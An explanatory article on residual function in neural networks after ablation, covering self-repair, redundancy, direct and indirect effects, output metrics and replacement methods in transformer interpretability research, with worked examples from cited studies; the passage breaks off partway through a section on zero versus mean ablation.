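# Residual Function After Removing Components of Neural Networks

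## What does it mean for function to remain after a part is removed?

Residual function is the part of a neural network's behaviour that remains after researchers remove a component they expected the whole behaviour to depend on. Researchers study it in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. One of the field's main methods is to remove a part, run the network again, and see what behaviour is lost, much like a lesion study in neuroscience. If the behaviour vanishes, the network needed the part, but if it only weakens, the result is much harder to interpret. The part may matter less than the researcher thought, the removal may have been flawed, or another part may produce the behaviour once the original is missing.

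### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector of each token on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in a form that suits experiments. No head or block overwrites a vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. (The stream has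 nothing to do with residual function beyond the shared word.)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

In an invented example, a model receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the correct next word is "Rome". A researcher picks "Paris" as the wrong answer for comparison. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of that wrong answer, here 4.0. Under the softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the margin, so the model gives "Rome" about 55 times the probability of "Paris". At a margin of 0, the two would be equally likely.

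Since the stream is a sum, the margin is nearly one too. Leaving out constants,

margin = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · (u_Rome − u_Paris) / s

where each c is what one component added to the stream, the two u's are the unembedding's vectors for the two words, and s is the factor by which a last normalisation step rescales the stream. A component here means any part on which a researcher can intervene separately: a layer, a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the network computes during a run). With s held fixed, every component has its own share of the 4.0. That share is its direct effect, as opposed to its total effect, which also takes in whatever the component changes in later layers. The sum is only approximate once a researcher starts removing things, because s can shift as well, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair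 in Language Models*, showed.

Suppose that attention head A attends strongly from the end of the prompt to "Colosseum", and that its weights favour city names. The researcher believes, based on this evidence, that head A supplies the answer.

### Taking a part out

The obvious test is ablation, which many papers call knockout. The researcher runs the model on the same prompt but replaces head A's output with something that lacks its normal information about the input, such as zeros or the head's average output over many prompts. The weights stay the same, and every later layer computes as usual on the altered residual stream.

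If the belief about head A is right, the margin should fall to near 0, but it falls only to 2.5. The model still ranks Rome first, with about 12 times the probability of Paris, so a researcher who counted only right answers would have noticed no change.

Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same operation. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, simplifies it to two prompts and three runs. To apply this to the example, the researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in the city of" and saves head A's output. The researcher then runs the model normally on the Colosseum prompt to get a baseline, and runs that prompt again with the saved Louvre output in place of head A's own. If the answer moves towards Paris, head A carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

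Patching is more precise because the choice of the second prompt determines what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that activations hold many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Ablation removes all of these together, while patching changes only what differs between the prompts. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, for example, would locate the handling of language without changing the information about the landmark. Putting the Louvre output into a Colosseum run tests whether head A's normal output is necessary for "Rome", while putting the Colosseum output into a Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome". Either can be true without the other. A patch from the Louvre prompt also adds information about the Louvre, so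 if head A supplied the whole answer, its patched output would favor "Paris" and the margin should be well below 0.

### Early evidence that networks survive removals

Partial survival of this kind is common, and researchers found it in image classifiers before they looked for it in language models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as a transformer's layers do. They trained one with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and deleted blocks without retraining. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was around 0.2, compared with 0.9 for guessing. In a network of the older VGG design, where each layer feeds only the next, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. They explain the residual network's tolerance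 by the number of routes through it. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ routes from input to output, and deleting ten leaves 2⁴⁴. This explains why performance doesn't collapse, but it doesn't establish what information travels along each route. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found similar tolerance in language models, which kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or neighbouring ones swapped.

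In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) clamped individual units to zero to test whether the units that respond to one class above all others, which a researcher would naturally single out, are also the ones that matter. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was only weakly related to the damage from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units did little damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that overall accuracy doesn't show all of the damage, since certain units matter a good deal for a few classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cautions that removing units one at a time can mislead when several units do the same job.

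The standard early reference on removing attention heads is *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). They took a transformer that translates English into French and individually removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence. Only 8 removals changed the translation score significantly, and half of those improved it. But when they removed many heads together, they could prune only about 20% of the heads across the whole model before quality dropped sharply. The figure was about 40% for BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

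Michel and colleagues called a head redundant if the model did comparably well without it. This definition is looser than the one used below because it also covers a head with no role in translation, whose removal would leave nothing to explain. Residual function needs explaining only when there is separate evidence that the removed part was performing the function, as there is for head A.

### Four ways to arrive at 2.5

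The least interesting possibility is that the remaining margin is noise. Suppose the researcher tried five landmark prompts, and after the ablation the margins were 7.5, 5.0, 3.5, −1.5 and −2.0. The mean is 2.5, but the margins vary so much that five prompts could easily give that mean even if the average over thousands were 0. The replacement can add further variation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters and drew the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. The removed layer's contribution averaged roughly zero over those prompts, but single replacements varied substantially around that average.

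Incomplete removal means that head A's information still reaches the answer. The researcher may have replaced the head's output with its average over prompts mostly about Rome, so that the average itself favours Rome by 2.5. Or the researcher may have replaced the output only at the last token, while the head also acts at an earlier token and affects the answer from there through later layers.

Such open paths are easy to overlook. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026), a preprint on convolutional networks that label long sequences, describes a network whose convolutions reached just 9 positions. It attained an accuracy of 0.967, although 9 positions of context should allow no more than about 0.548. The missing context came through a normalisation layer, which computed its statistics over the entire sequence and so gave every position information about the whole. Transformers normally normalise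 each token separately, which rules out this particular path, but a researcher can still block the path shown in an architecture diagram and overlook another that carries the information.

Under redundancy, the original belief that head A supplied the whole answer was wrong. Before the removal, A supplied 1.5 and head B supplied the other 2.5. Removing A takes away its 1.5 and leaves B's contribution unchanged.

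*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a preprint on models that handle both images and text, reports that removing a group of 21 attention heads from Qwen-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, changed its answer on some examples. In 85.5% of those examples, removing any one of these heads alone did not change the answer. Single removals still lowered the original answer's margin over the alternative by 0.2 to 1.7, so part of the apparent robustness came from measuring only the final answer, which stays the same until the margin crosses zero. In PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

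Under self-repair, or compensation, the belief about head A was correct, since A supplied the full 4.0 in the intact network and B supplied nothing. But B comes later in the network, so removing A's output from the stream changes B's input, and B then adds 2.5 in favour of Rome. A component that normally contributes little but contributes more once another is removed is called a backup. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. The network's weights are unchanged and B computes the same function as before, so the biological terms do not mean that the network detects an injury.

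B need not switch on, either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed one in the intact network, in proportion to its signal, and that ablation only removes this opposition. In the example, A might supply 4.0, the rest of the network 2.5, and an opposing component −2.5, for a total of 4.0. Removing A also brings the opposing component to 0, because A's signal drove it, and leaves 2.5. This still counts as self-repair as defined here, since the ablation changes a later computation in a way that offsets part of the loss, but nothing in the network has taken over A's job.

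The table sets the simple version of each case side by side. The entries are contributions to the margin.

| Explanation | A, intact | B, intact | A's information after removal | B after removal | Margin observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 by chance |
| Incomplete removal | 4.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Redundancy | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Self-repair | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

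A researcher who runs a single ablation sees only the last column. Removing A and B together doesn't distinguish redundancy from self-repair, because the margin falls to 0 in both cases. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), a preprint on small transformers trained to sort, reports a result with the same ambiguity. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Single removals therefore understated what the components do. To tell whether the remaining components were already contributing before a removal, researchers have to compare their outputs before and after it.

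In real networks, redundancy and self-repair can occur together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model output that name. Removing all three lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. About a third of the backup heads' final contribution was therefore redundancy, already present before the removal, and the increase of 1.11 was self-repair.

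### When the remainder is functional

A residual effect is functional if behaviour depends on what remains, which a researcher can show with a further intervention that abolishes the effect. This is not a fifth explanation of the effect. If head B is redundant with head A, removing B as well takes the margin from 2.5 to 0. If B is a backup that outputs nothing in the intact run, a more specific test is to remove A and hold B's output at nothing, which also takes the margin to 0. The remainder is functional in both cases. The second test also distinguishes them, because a merely redundant B gives the same output with or without A, so holding it at that output leaves the margin at 2.5.

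Noise fails any such test because there is no effect to abolish. An open path can pass it. Closing the path brings the margin to 0, which shows that the network was using the information and that the first removal had missed some of it. A change inside the network can also have no function. For example, head B might add more in favour of Rome after the ablation while a later MLP block cancels the addition. B's response would be measurable, but preventing it would not change the answer.

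Gong and colleagues ran the freezing test on GPT-2 small. When they removed the three name movers and held the eight backup heads at their intact outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response is therefore functional, at least on this one task in one small model. But the loss is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, and the remaining margin of roughly 1.7 must come from something other than that response.

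## How is the remaining contribution measured?

An ablation measures how much the margin changes when a component is removed. That change combines the loss of what the component added with the effect of later components behaving differently because of the removal. To separate the two, the researcher has to work out how much the margin would have changed if nothing else had changed in the network.

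### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath and colleagues took their definitions from the statistics of cause and effect. Let Y(A, L) be the margin when head A's output is A and the outputs of all later components are L. A′ is the replacement for A's output, and L′ is what the later components produce once they have responded to it. Then

total effect = Y(A′, L′) − Y(A, L)

direct effect = Y(A′, L) − Y(A, L)

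indirect effect = Y(A, L′) − Y(A, L)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of component A. To measure the direct effect, the researcher replaces A's output but holds every later component at the output it has in the intact network. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps A's normal output but sets the later components to the outputs they would have after the ablation.

In the self-repair case of the Colosseum example, A contributes 4.0 to the margin in the intact network, and B's contribution rises from 0 to 2.5 when A is removed. The total effect of removing A is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5. If A were removed with B frozen at 0, the margin would fall to 0, so the direct effect is −4.0. If A were intact and B contributed 2.5, the margin would rise to 6.5, so the indirect effect is +2.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

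The margin is a sum of the components' shares. As long as the normalisation factor s stays fixed, replacing A's output c with c′ changes only A's own share, DE, by ΔDE = (c′ − c) · (u_Rome − u_Paris) / s. This change is the direct effect of the ablation, and computing it takes only the two outputs and the unembedding, not another run with the later components frozen. Even a small shift in s matters. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a fall of about 2% adds 0.2 to a margin of 10, even if no component's output changes.

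Only components at the last token can directly affect the next word, because anything computed at an earlier token has to pass through a later attention head. In McGrath and colleagues' model, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The researchers had expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, total effects were instead smaller than direct ones, which is how they noticed that later layers were compensating.

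"Indirect effect" also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. In much of the work on activation patching, the cause under study is the change of prompt, and the component is a stage through which that change acts. The effect of patching one head is then the prompt's "natural indirect effect" through the head, although it is the head's total effect in the terms used here. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a preprint, show that under this definition the parts need not add up to the whole:

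total effect of the prompt = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

The interaction is the amount by which a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing, and it can be large. Head 9 in layer 9 is one of GPT-2 small's name movers. Putting its normal output into a run on three unrelated names raised the margin by 2.575, but putting its output from the unrelated names into the normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294. The interaction is the second number minus the first, or −2.281. This head ranks first among the model's 144 heads by the first test and twelfth by the second. The two tests agree much better when the prompts are similar. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the tests was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names, and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones.

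A small drop in performance after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head can do little, because the drop measures what the head adds when the rest of the network is working normally.

### Subtracting the expected loss

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the loss that occurs and the loss that the direct effect predicts:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

An alternative to a margin is the logit of the correct next token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The average is subtracted because adding the same amount to every logit changes the raw logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

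In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. The replacement comes from unrelated text and contributes about nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The result can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components did worse without the head and made the logit fall further. If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, a negative value instead means that later components offset part of the gain from removing it. For example, removing a head with a direct effect of −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the value is again −0.3.

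Self-repair can also exceed the original direct effect. If the logit had risen by 0.1 after the helpful head was removed, the self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head's direct effect of 0.5, and the model would predict that token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda saw this on individual tokens, which is one reason to be careful with the word "repair".

The step from ΔDE to −0.5 is a shortcut that holds only if the replacement contributes nothing. In the incomplete-removal case of the Colosseum example, the average that replaces A's output still favours Rome by 2.5. A's share falls from 4.0 to 2.5 and the margin falls by the same 1.5, so the self-repair is 0. A researcher who assumed that A's share had fallen by the full 4.0 would calculate −1.5 + 4.0 = 2.5 and wrongly report self-repair. The replacement's direct effect is easy to compute, so there is little reason to assume it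 is zero.

A more basic limit is that the formula only measures the repair of direct effects. Suppose a head has no direct effect on the answer but influences where a later head attends. Its ΔDE is 0, so the formula counts any loss from removing it as breakage, even if a third head compensates and prevents a much larger loss. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work.

### Adding up the later changes

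McGrath and colleagues approach the same quantity from the other side. They compute the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation and add up the changes:

compensatory effect = Σ ΔDE (later attention layers) + Σ ΔDE (later MLP blocks)

If s stays fixed, the compensatory effect, the self-repair and the indirect effect are equal (+2.5 in the Colosseum example). If s changes, Rushing and Nanda's figure also includes the effect of that change. The sum has the advantage of showing which layers responded. It also separates self-repair from redundancy, since a merely redundant head has a ΔDE of 0.

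It doesn't show what kind of response occurred. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which x is a component's output, equal to the input u, and f is everything that later components do:

y = x + f(x, u)

They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to 0. One is erasure, f = −x, where later components cancel whatever x contributes. They call the other self-repair, in a narrower sense than the one used here, where f is 0 when x equals u and is u otherwise. The example below shows both functions with u = 4.

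| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-repair, x removed | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, the total effect is zero, the direct effect is −4, and the compensatory effect is +4, so none of these measures distinguishes a network that never used x from one that replaced it. The cases differ in the value of y and in the value of f in the intact run, which is −4 under erasure and 0 under self-repair. Reporting only changes omits this information.

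Partial erasure raises measured self-repair in the same way. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an earlier component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the earlier component gives a self-repair of 0.7x.

### Measuring a later component by removing it

All of these measures rely on reading a component's output directly through the unembedding. Ahmad and colleagues object that this reading becomes less reliable the further a component is from the end of the network, and they think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They measure a later component by its total effect instead.

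The model judges statements true or false, and each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The first intervention weakens or reverses the signal in the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. The second, made in the altered model, replaces a later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed under the matching alteration. The component's contribution is the margin lost in this second step, which is then repeated in the intact model for comparison. Each contribution is the difference between two margins from the same version of the model, so whatever the first intervention added to both cancels out.

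For one neuron in layer 38 of the model Gemma-2-9B-it, the contribution rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers strengthened the first intervention. The change alone, +6.0, would not show that the neuron initially worked against the verdict. The method requires more runs, and so far the researchers have tried it mainly on this task.

Gong and colleagues also measure a candidate by removing it, once with the main heads in place and once without them. In a check on GPT-2 small, they reduced the name movers from full strength to zero in steps of a quarter. As they did so, the margin lost by removing a backup head rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, and the size of the backups' output vectors grew by 15%. The output vectors of random comparison heads grew by 0.6%, and removing those heads never reduced the margin. The two measures agree here, but size is the weaker evidence because a larger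 vector need not favour the right answer.

### What the output metric can hide

The measures described so far use logits or margins, but many studies use accuracy or probability instead, which can hide a large loss. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and an ablation lowers the margin from 10 to 5. The model has lost half of its preference for the right answer but still chooses it, and that answer's probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993. If the margin had started at 2.5, the same loss of 5 would have made the model choose the wrong answer, and the right answer's probability would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.08.

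| Metric | Margin 10 → 5 | Margin 2.5 → −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin | −5 | −5 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.99995 → 0.993 | 0.92 → 0.08 |
| Accuracy | right → right | right → wrong |
| KL divergence from the intact output | 0.006 | 2.12 |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the intact network's probability for a token and q is the ablated network's, the divergence is Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over every possible token. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

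Heimersheim and Nanda favour the margin because components add to logits. A component that always adds 2 to the right answer's logit gets the same score on every prompt, but it can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the other components' contributions. Accuracy is worse for finding small contributions, because only the component that happens to push the answer over the threshold gets any credit. The logarithm of the probability works well until the right answer is clearly the most likely, and then it hardly changes.

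Measuring probability can also miss harmful components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the two heads in GPT-2 small known to make the correct name less likely. They ran the model on a prompt with the names changed, restored one head's normal output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 on the changed prompt, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected, and one of the two lowered it by only 0.022. They detected both heads when they used the margin, which has no lower limit.

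The metric also affects where a function appears to be. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, and compared the effects at the last token of the subject's name with those at its middle tokens. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by margin.

The margin misses some changes too. If an ablation lowers the logits of both "Rome" and "Paris" by 5, the margin between them stays the same, though the model may now answer with a third word. This helps a researcher who wants to ignore components that promote city names in general, but not one who wants to know whether the model still works. The margin can also change because the wrong answer's logit changed, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately. KL divergence detects any change in the output, including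 changes unrelated to the task, but it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

Two preprints on models of around a billion parameters show that the problem arises in practice. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two combinations of model and task in which ablating the supposed circuit shrank the margin but left accuracy essentially unchanged. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), one ablation in Pythia 1B produced a z-score (a distance in standard deviations) of 1.95 for the model's average prediction loss and −52.5 for the logit of the target token. Many researchers would dismiss the first result as chance, but not the second. Additional metrics take little compute once the run is done, so there is little reason to report only one.

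### The fraction of function remaining

Margins differ in scale between models and tasks, so researchers often convert them into fractions:

fraction remaining = (ablated − floor) / (intact − floor)

The floor is the score that counts as no function. With a floor of 0, the Colosseum example retains 2.5/4.0, or 62.5%, of its function. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the complement of this figure, the fractional decrease in the margin, and prefers it to the share of answers that flip. Zhang and Nanda instead set the floor at the model's score on the changed prompt. If the Louvre prompt gives a margin of −4.0, the same ablation leaves 6.5/8.0, or about 81%. Both figures are valid, but they are not comparable because they use different floors.

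Removing everything doesn't provide a natural floor either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and lowered the margin by 3.68, but patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.8. If a drop of 3.68 meant complete loss of the function, the circuit alone would account for about 130% of it.

The fraction remaining also differs from the fraction repaired, which is the self-repair divided by the removed component's direct effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the fraction repaired is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A network with pure redundancy can keep 62.5% of its function without any self-repair.

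Both fractions become unreliable when the intact effect is small. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on one token, with self-repair of 1.0, and a direct effect of 0.01 on another, with self-repair of 0.1. The fractions are 50% and 1,000%, and their average is 525%, almost all of it from the token on which the head had almost no effect. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so the intact effect is usually small. When Rushing and Nanda averaged such fractions over ordinary text, they got values too extreme to interpret.

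They responded by keeping only the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, and by clipping every fraction to between 0 and 100%. The resulting averages are readable but harder to interpret. They point out that an average of 30% could mean that about 30% of the effect was repaired on every token, or that 30% of tokens reached the 100% limit and the rest had no repair. Dividing the total self-repair by the total direct effect avoids the problem, and gives 1.1/2.01, or 55%, for the two tokens above. McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line to the compensatory effect against the direct effect over all prompts and reported its slope, which also avoids dividing prompt by prompt.

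Accuracy has the same weakness. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, one ablation cut a model's accuracy to a quarter of its intact value, but the drop was only from 1% to 0.25%.

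## Does the result depend on what replaces the removed part?

The fraction of function that remains also depends on what replaces the removed output. In the Colosseum example, suppose head A supplies the whole margin of 4.0 and nothing compensates for its loss. If the researcher replaces A's output with zeros, the margin falls by 4.0, to 0. If the researcher instead uses A's output from the Louvre prompt, which favours "Paris" by 4.0, the margin falls by 8.0, to −4.0.

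### Five replacement values

Let A(x) be the component's normal output on a prompt x, M(x) the network's output on that prompt, and M(x, a) the network's output when the researcher replaces A(x) with a and recomputes the later components. The methods differ only in the choice of a.

| Method | Replacement a | What the replacement still carries |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing |
| Mean | E[A(x′)], the average over a set of prompts | what those prompts have in common |
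| Resample | A(x′), for a randomly drawn prompt x′ | what the prompts have in common, plus details of x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | everything about x that the edit left alone |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the smallest average loss | whatever single value suits the set of prompts best |

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets a component's output to zero. In a transformer this is equivalent to deleting the component, since each component only adds its output to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias term. Zero ablation shows an engineer exactly what deleting a head would do, but it is less clear evidence of what information the head carried. The head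 may produce roughly the same large output on every prompt, and later components, which learned their weights with that output present, can fail without it even if it carried no information about the prompt.

Mean ablation keeps this constant part and removes only what varies between prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows that the mean is the best possible constant if the later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is a squared error. Real networks are far from linear, and the mean can be a value that later layers never receive from the component. For example, if a neuron outputs 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, its mean is 0. Means can also leak information. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, and only the longest prompt has a token at the last position, so the average there would be that prompt's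 own output. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

In resample ablation, every replacement is a value that the component actually produces, but it may contradict the rest of the stream. The conflict is worse when the prompts differ in structure, because an output computed for a name may replace one computed for a verb. Li and Janson saw relatively high losses on the GPT-2 small task of choosing between two names, which uses several sentence templates. Losses were relatively low on a task with a single template, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18".

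Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by editing only the words that matter. In the task about years, the edited prompt gives the first year as 1801, so any later year is a valid ending. As in other activation patching, the component still passes on whatever information the two prompts share, so the removal is incomplete if the goal is to measure everything the component does. A suitable second prompt must also exist. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than the version without "not", so every token after "not" is one position off from its counterpart.

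None of these methods guarantees normal inputs for later components. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurred in training. The unusual combination matters only if it changes the answer.

### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component normally carries about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The false information can make later components treat the prompt as a different one, or clash with the rest of the residual stream and produce activations unlike any in training.

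Their smallest example has two possible prompts and two labels, and the network relies entirely on one component to choose the right label. Without the component's information, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the intact output. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other prompt, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. In both cases, the only information the component carried was which of the two prompts the network had received. In the Colosseum example, deletion causes the fall from 4.0 to 0, and spoofing causes the further fall to −4.0.

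They designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible. It uses one constant for all prompts in the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here L is the KL divergence from the intact network's output, and E is the average over the task's prompts. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

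No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a smaller average loss than the best constant, a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better. A resampled value is a constant on each draw, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, none lower than that of a*. Li and Janson attribute all of the loss beyond that of a* to spoofing, since none of these methods gives the network information about the individual prompt.

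They measured its size by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks on the names task. The third column below is optimal ablation's loss as a share of the other method's loss.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's share, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
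| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the extra loss is all spoofing, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Zero ablation also ranks the components very differently from counterfactual ablation. Optimal ablation, which substitutes an optimised constant, nearly agrees with counterfactual ablation for the median component, but their average losses differ more than eightfold. For a minority of components, counterfactual ablation must therefore cause a large loss and optimal ablation a much smaller one.

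Among the methods that ignore the prompt, optimal ablation always gives the smallest loss and so the most remaining function. But Li and Janson acknowledge that some of this function may come from mechanisms that the network did not use for the task until the constant brought them out. They think this is unlikely when the task is complex, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already found something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over on the names task when the name movers are ablated.

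An optimised constant can also achieve a low loss by making the most common answer more likely. If most of the prompts are about Rome, the constant with the smallest loss will make "Rome" more likely, as the mean did in the earlier example of incomplete removal. The prompts therefore need a balanced set of answers. If a component always delivers specific information, there may be no neutral value to replace it with, in which case some spoofing remains.

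Li and Janson applied the same comparison to circuits, small subsets of a network's connections that are meant to perform a task on their own. They kept 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and ablated the rest. On the names task, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

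The choice of method also changed how well an existing circuit compared with alternatives. Wang and colleagues had worked out the circuit for the names task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than theirs. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as further evidence that spoofing had inflated the handmade circuit's losses. But they tuned the constants together with the circuits, so the constants may also compensate for a circuit's missing connections.

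### Corrupting the prompt

Some patching experiments run the network on a corrupted prompt, restore a component's normal output, and measure how much of the original answer comes back. Researchers can corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the network's input, or by replacing the subject with a different one. Zhang and Nanda showed that this choice can change which components appear to matter. They recommend replacing the subject, which gives the network an ordinary input rather than embeddings that correspond to no word.

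Li and Janson measured how large such differences can be in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise with three times the normal standard deviation of the embeddings reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant reduced it to 8.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that adding noise to the original embedding does not fully remove it.

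They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token.

| Share of the lost probability recovered | Noise | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best group of layers | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

A researcher who used noise would conclude that many layers each help a little, while one who used the constant would conclude that a few layers contribute most of the effect. The high peak with the constant is partly by design, because Li and Janson trained each constant to make the restored answer as good as possible. The low values in the middle layers are harder to explain this way, since the constants there were trained for the same purpose.

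### When zeros and averages disagree

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small single-author preprint, Yavuz (2026) reports a case in which the choice of replacement reverses the conclusion. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons from two layers, mainly by how much the margin fell when they were set to zero.

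Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the group, and zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would take these results as good evidence that the neurons help the model pick the right capital.

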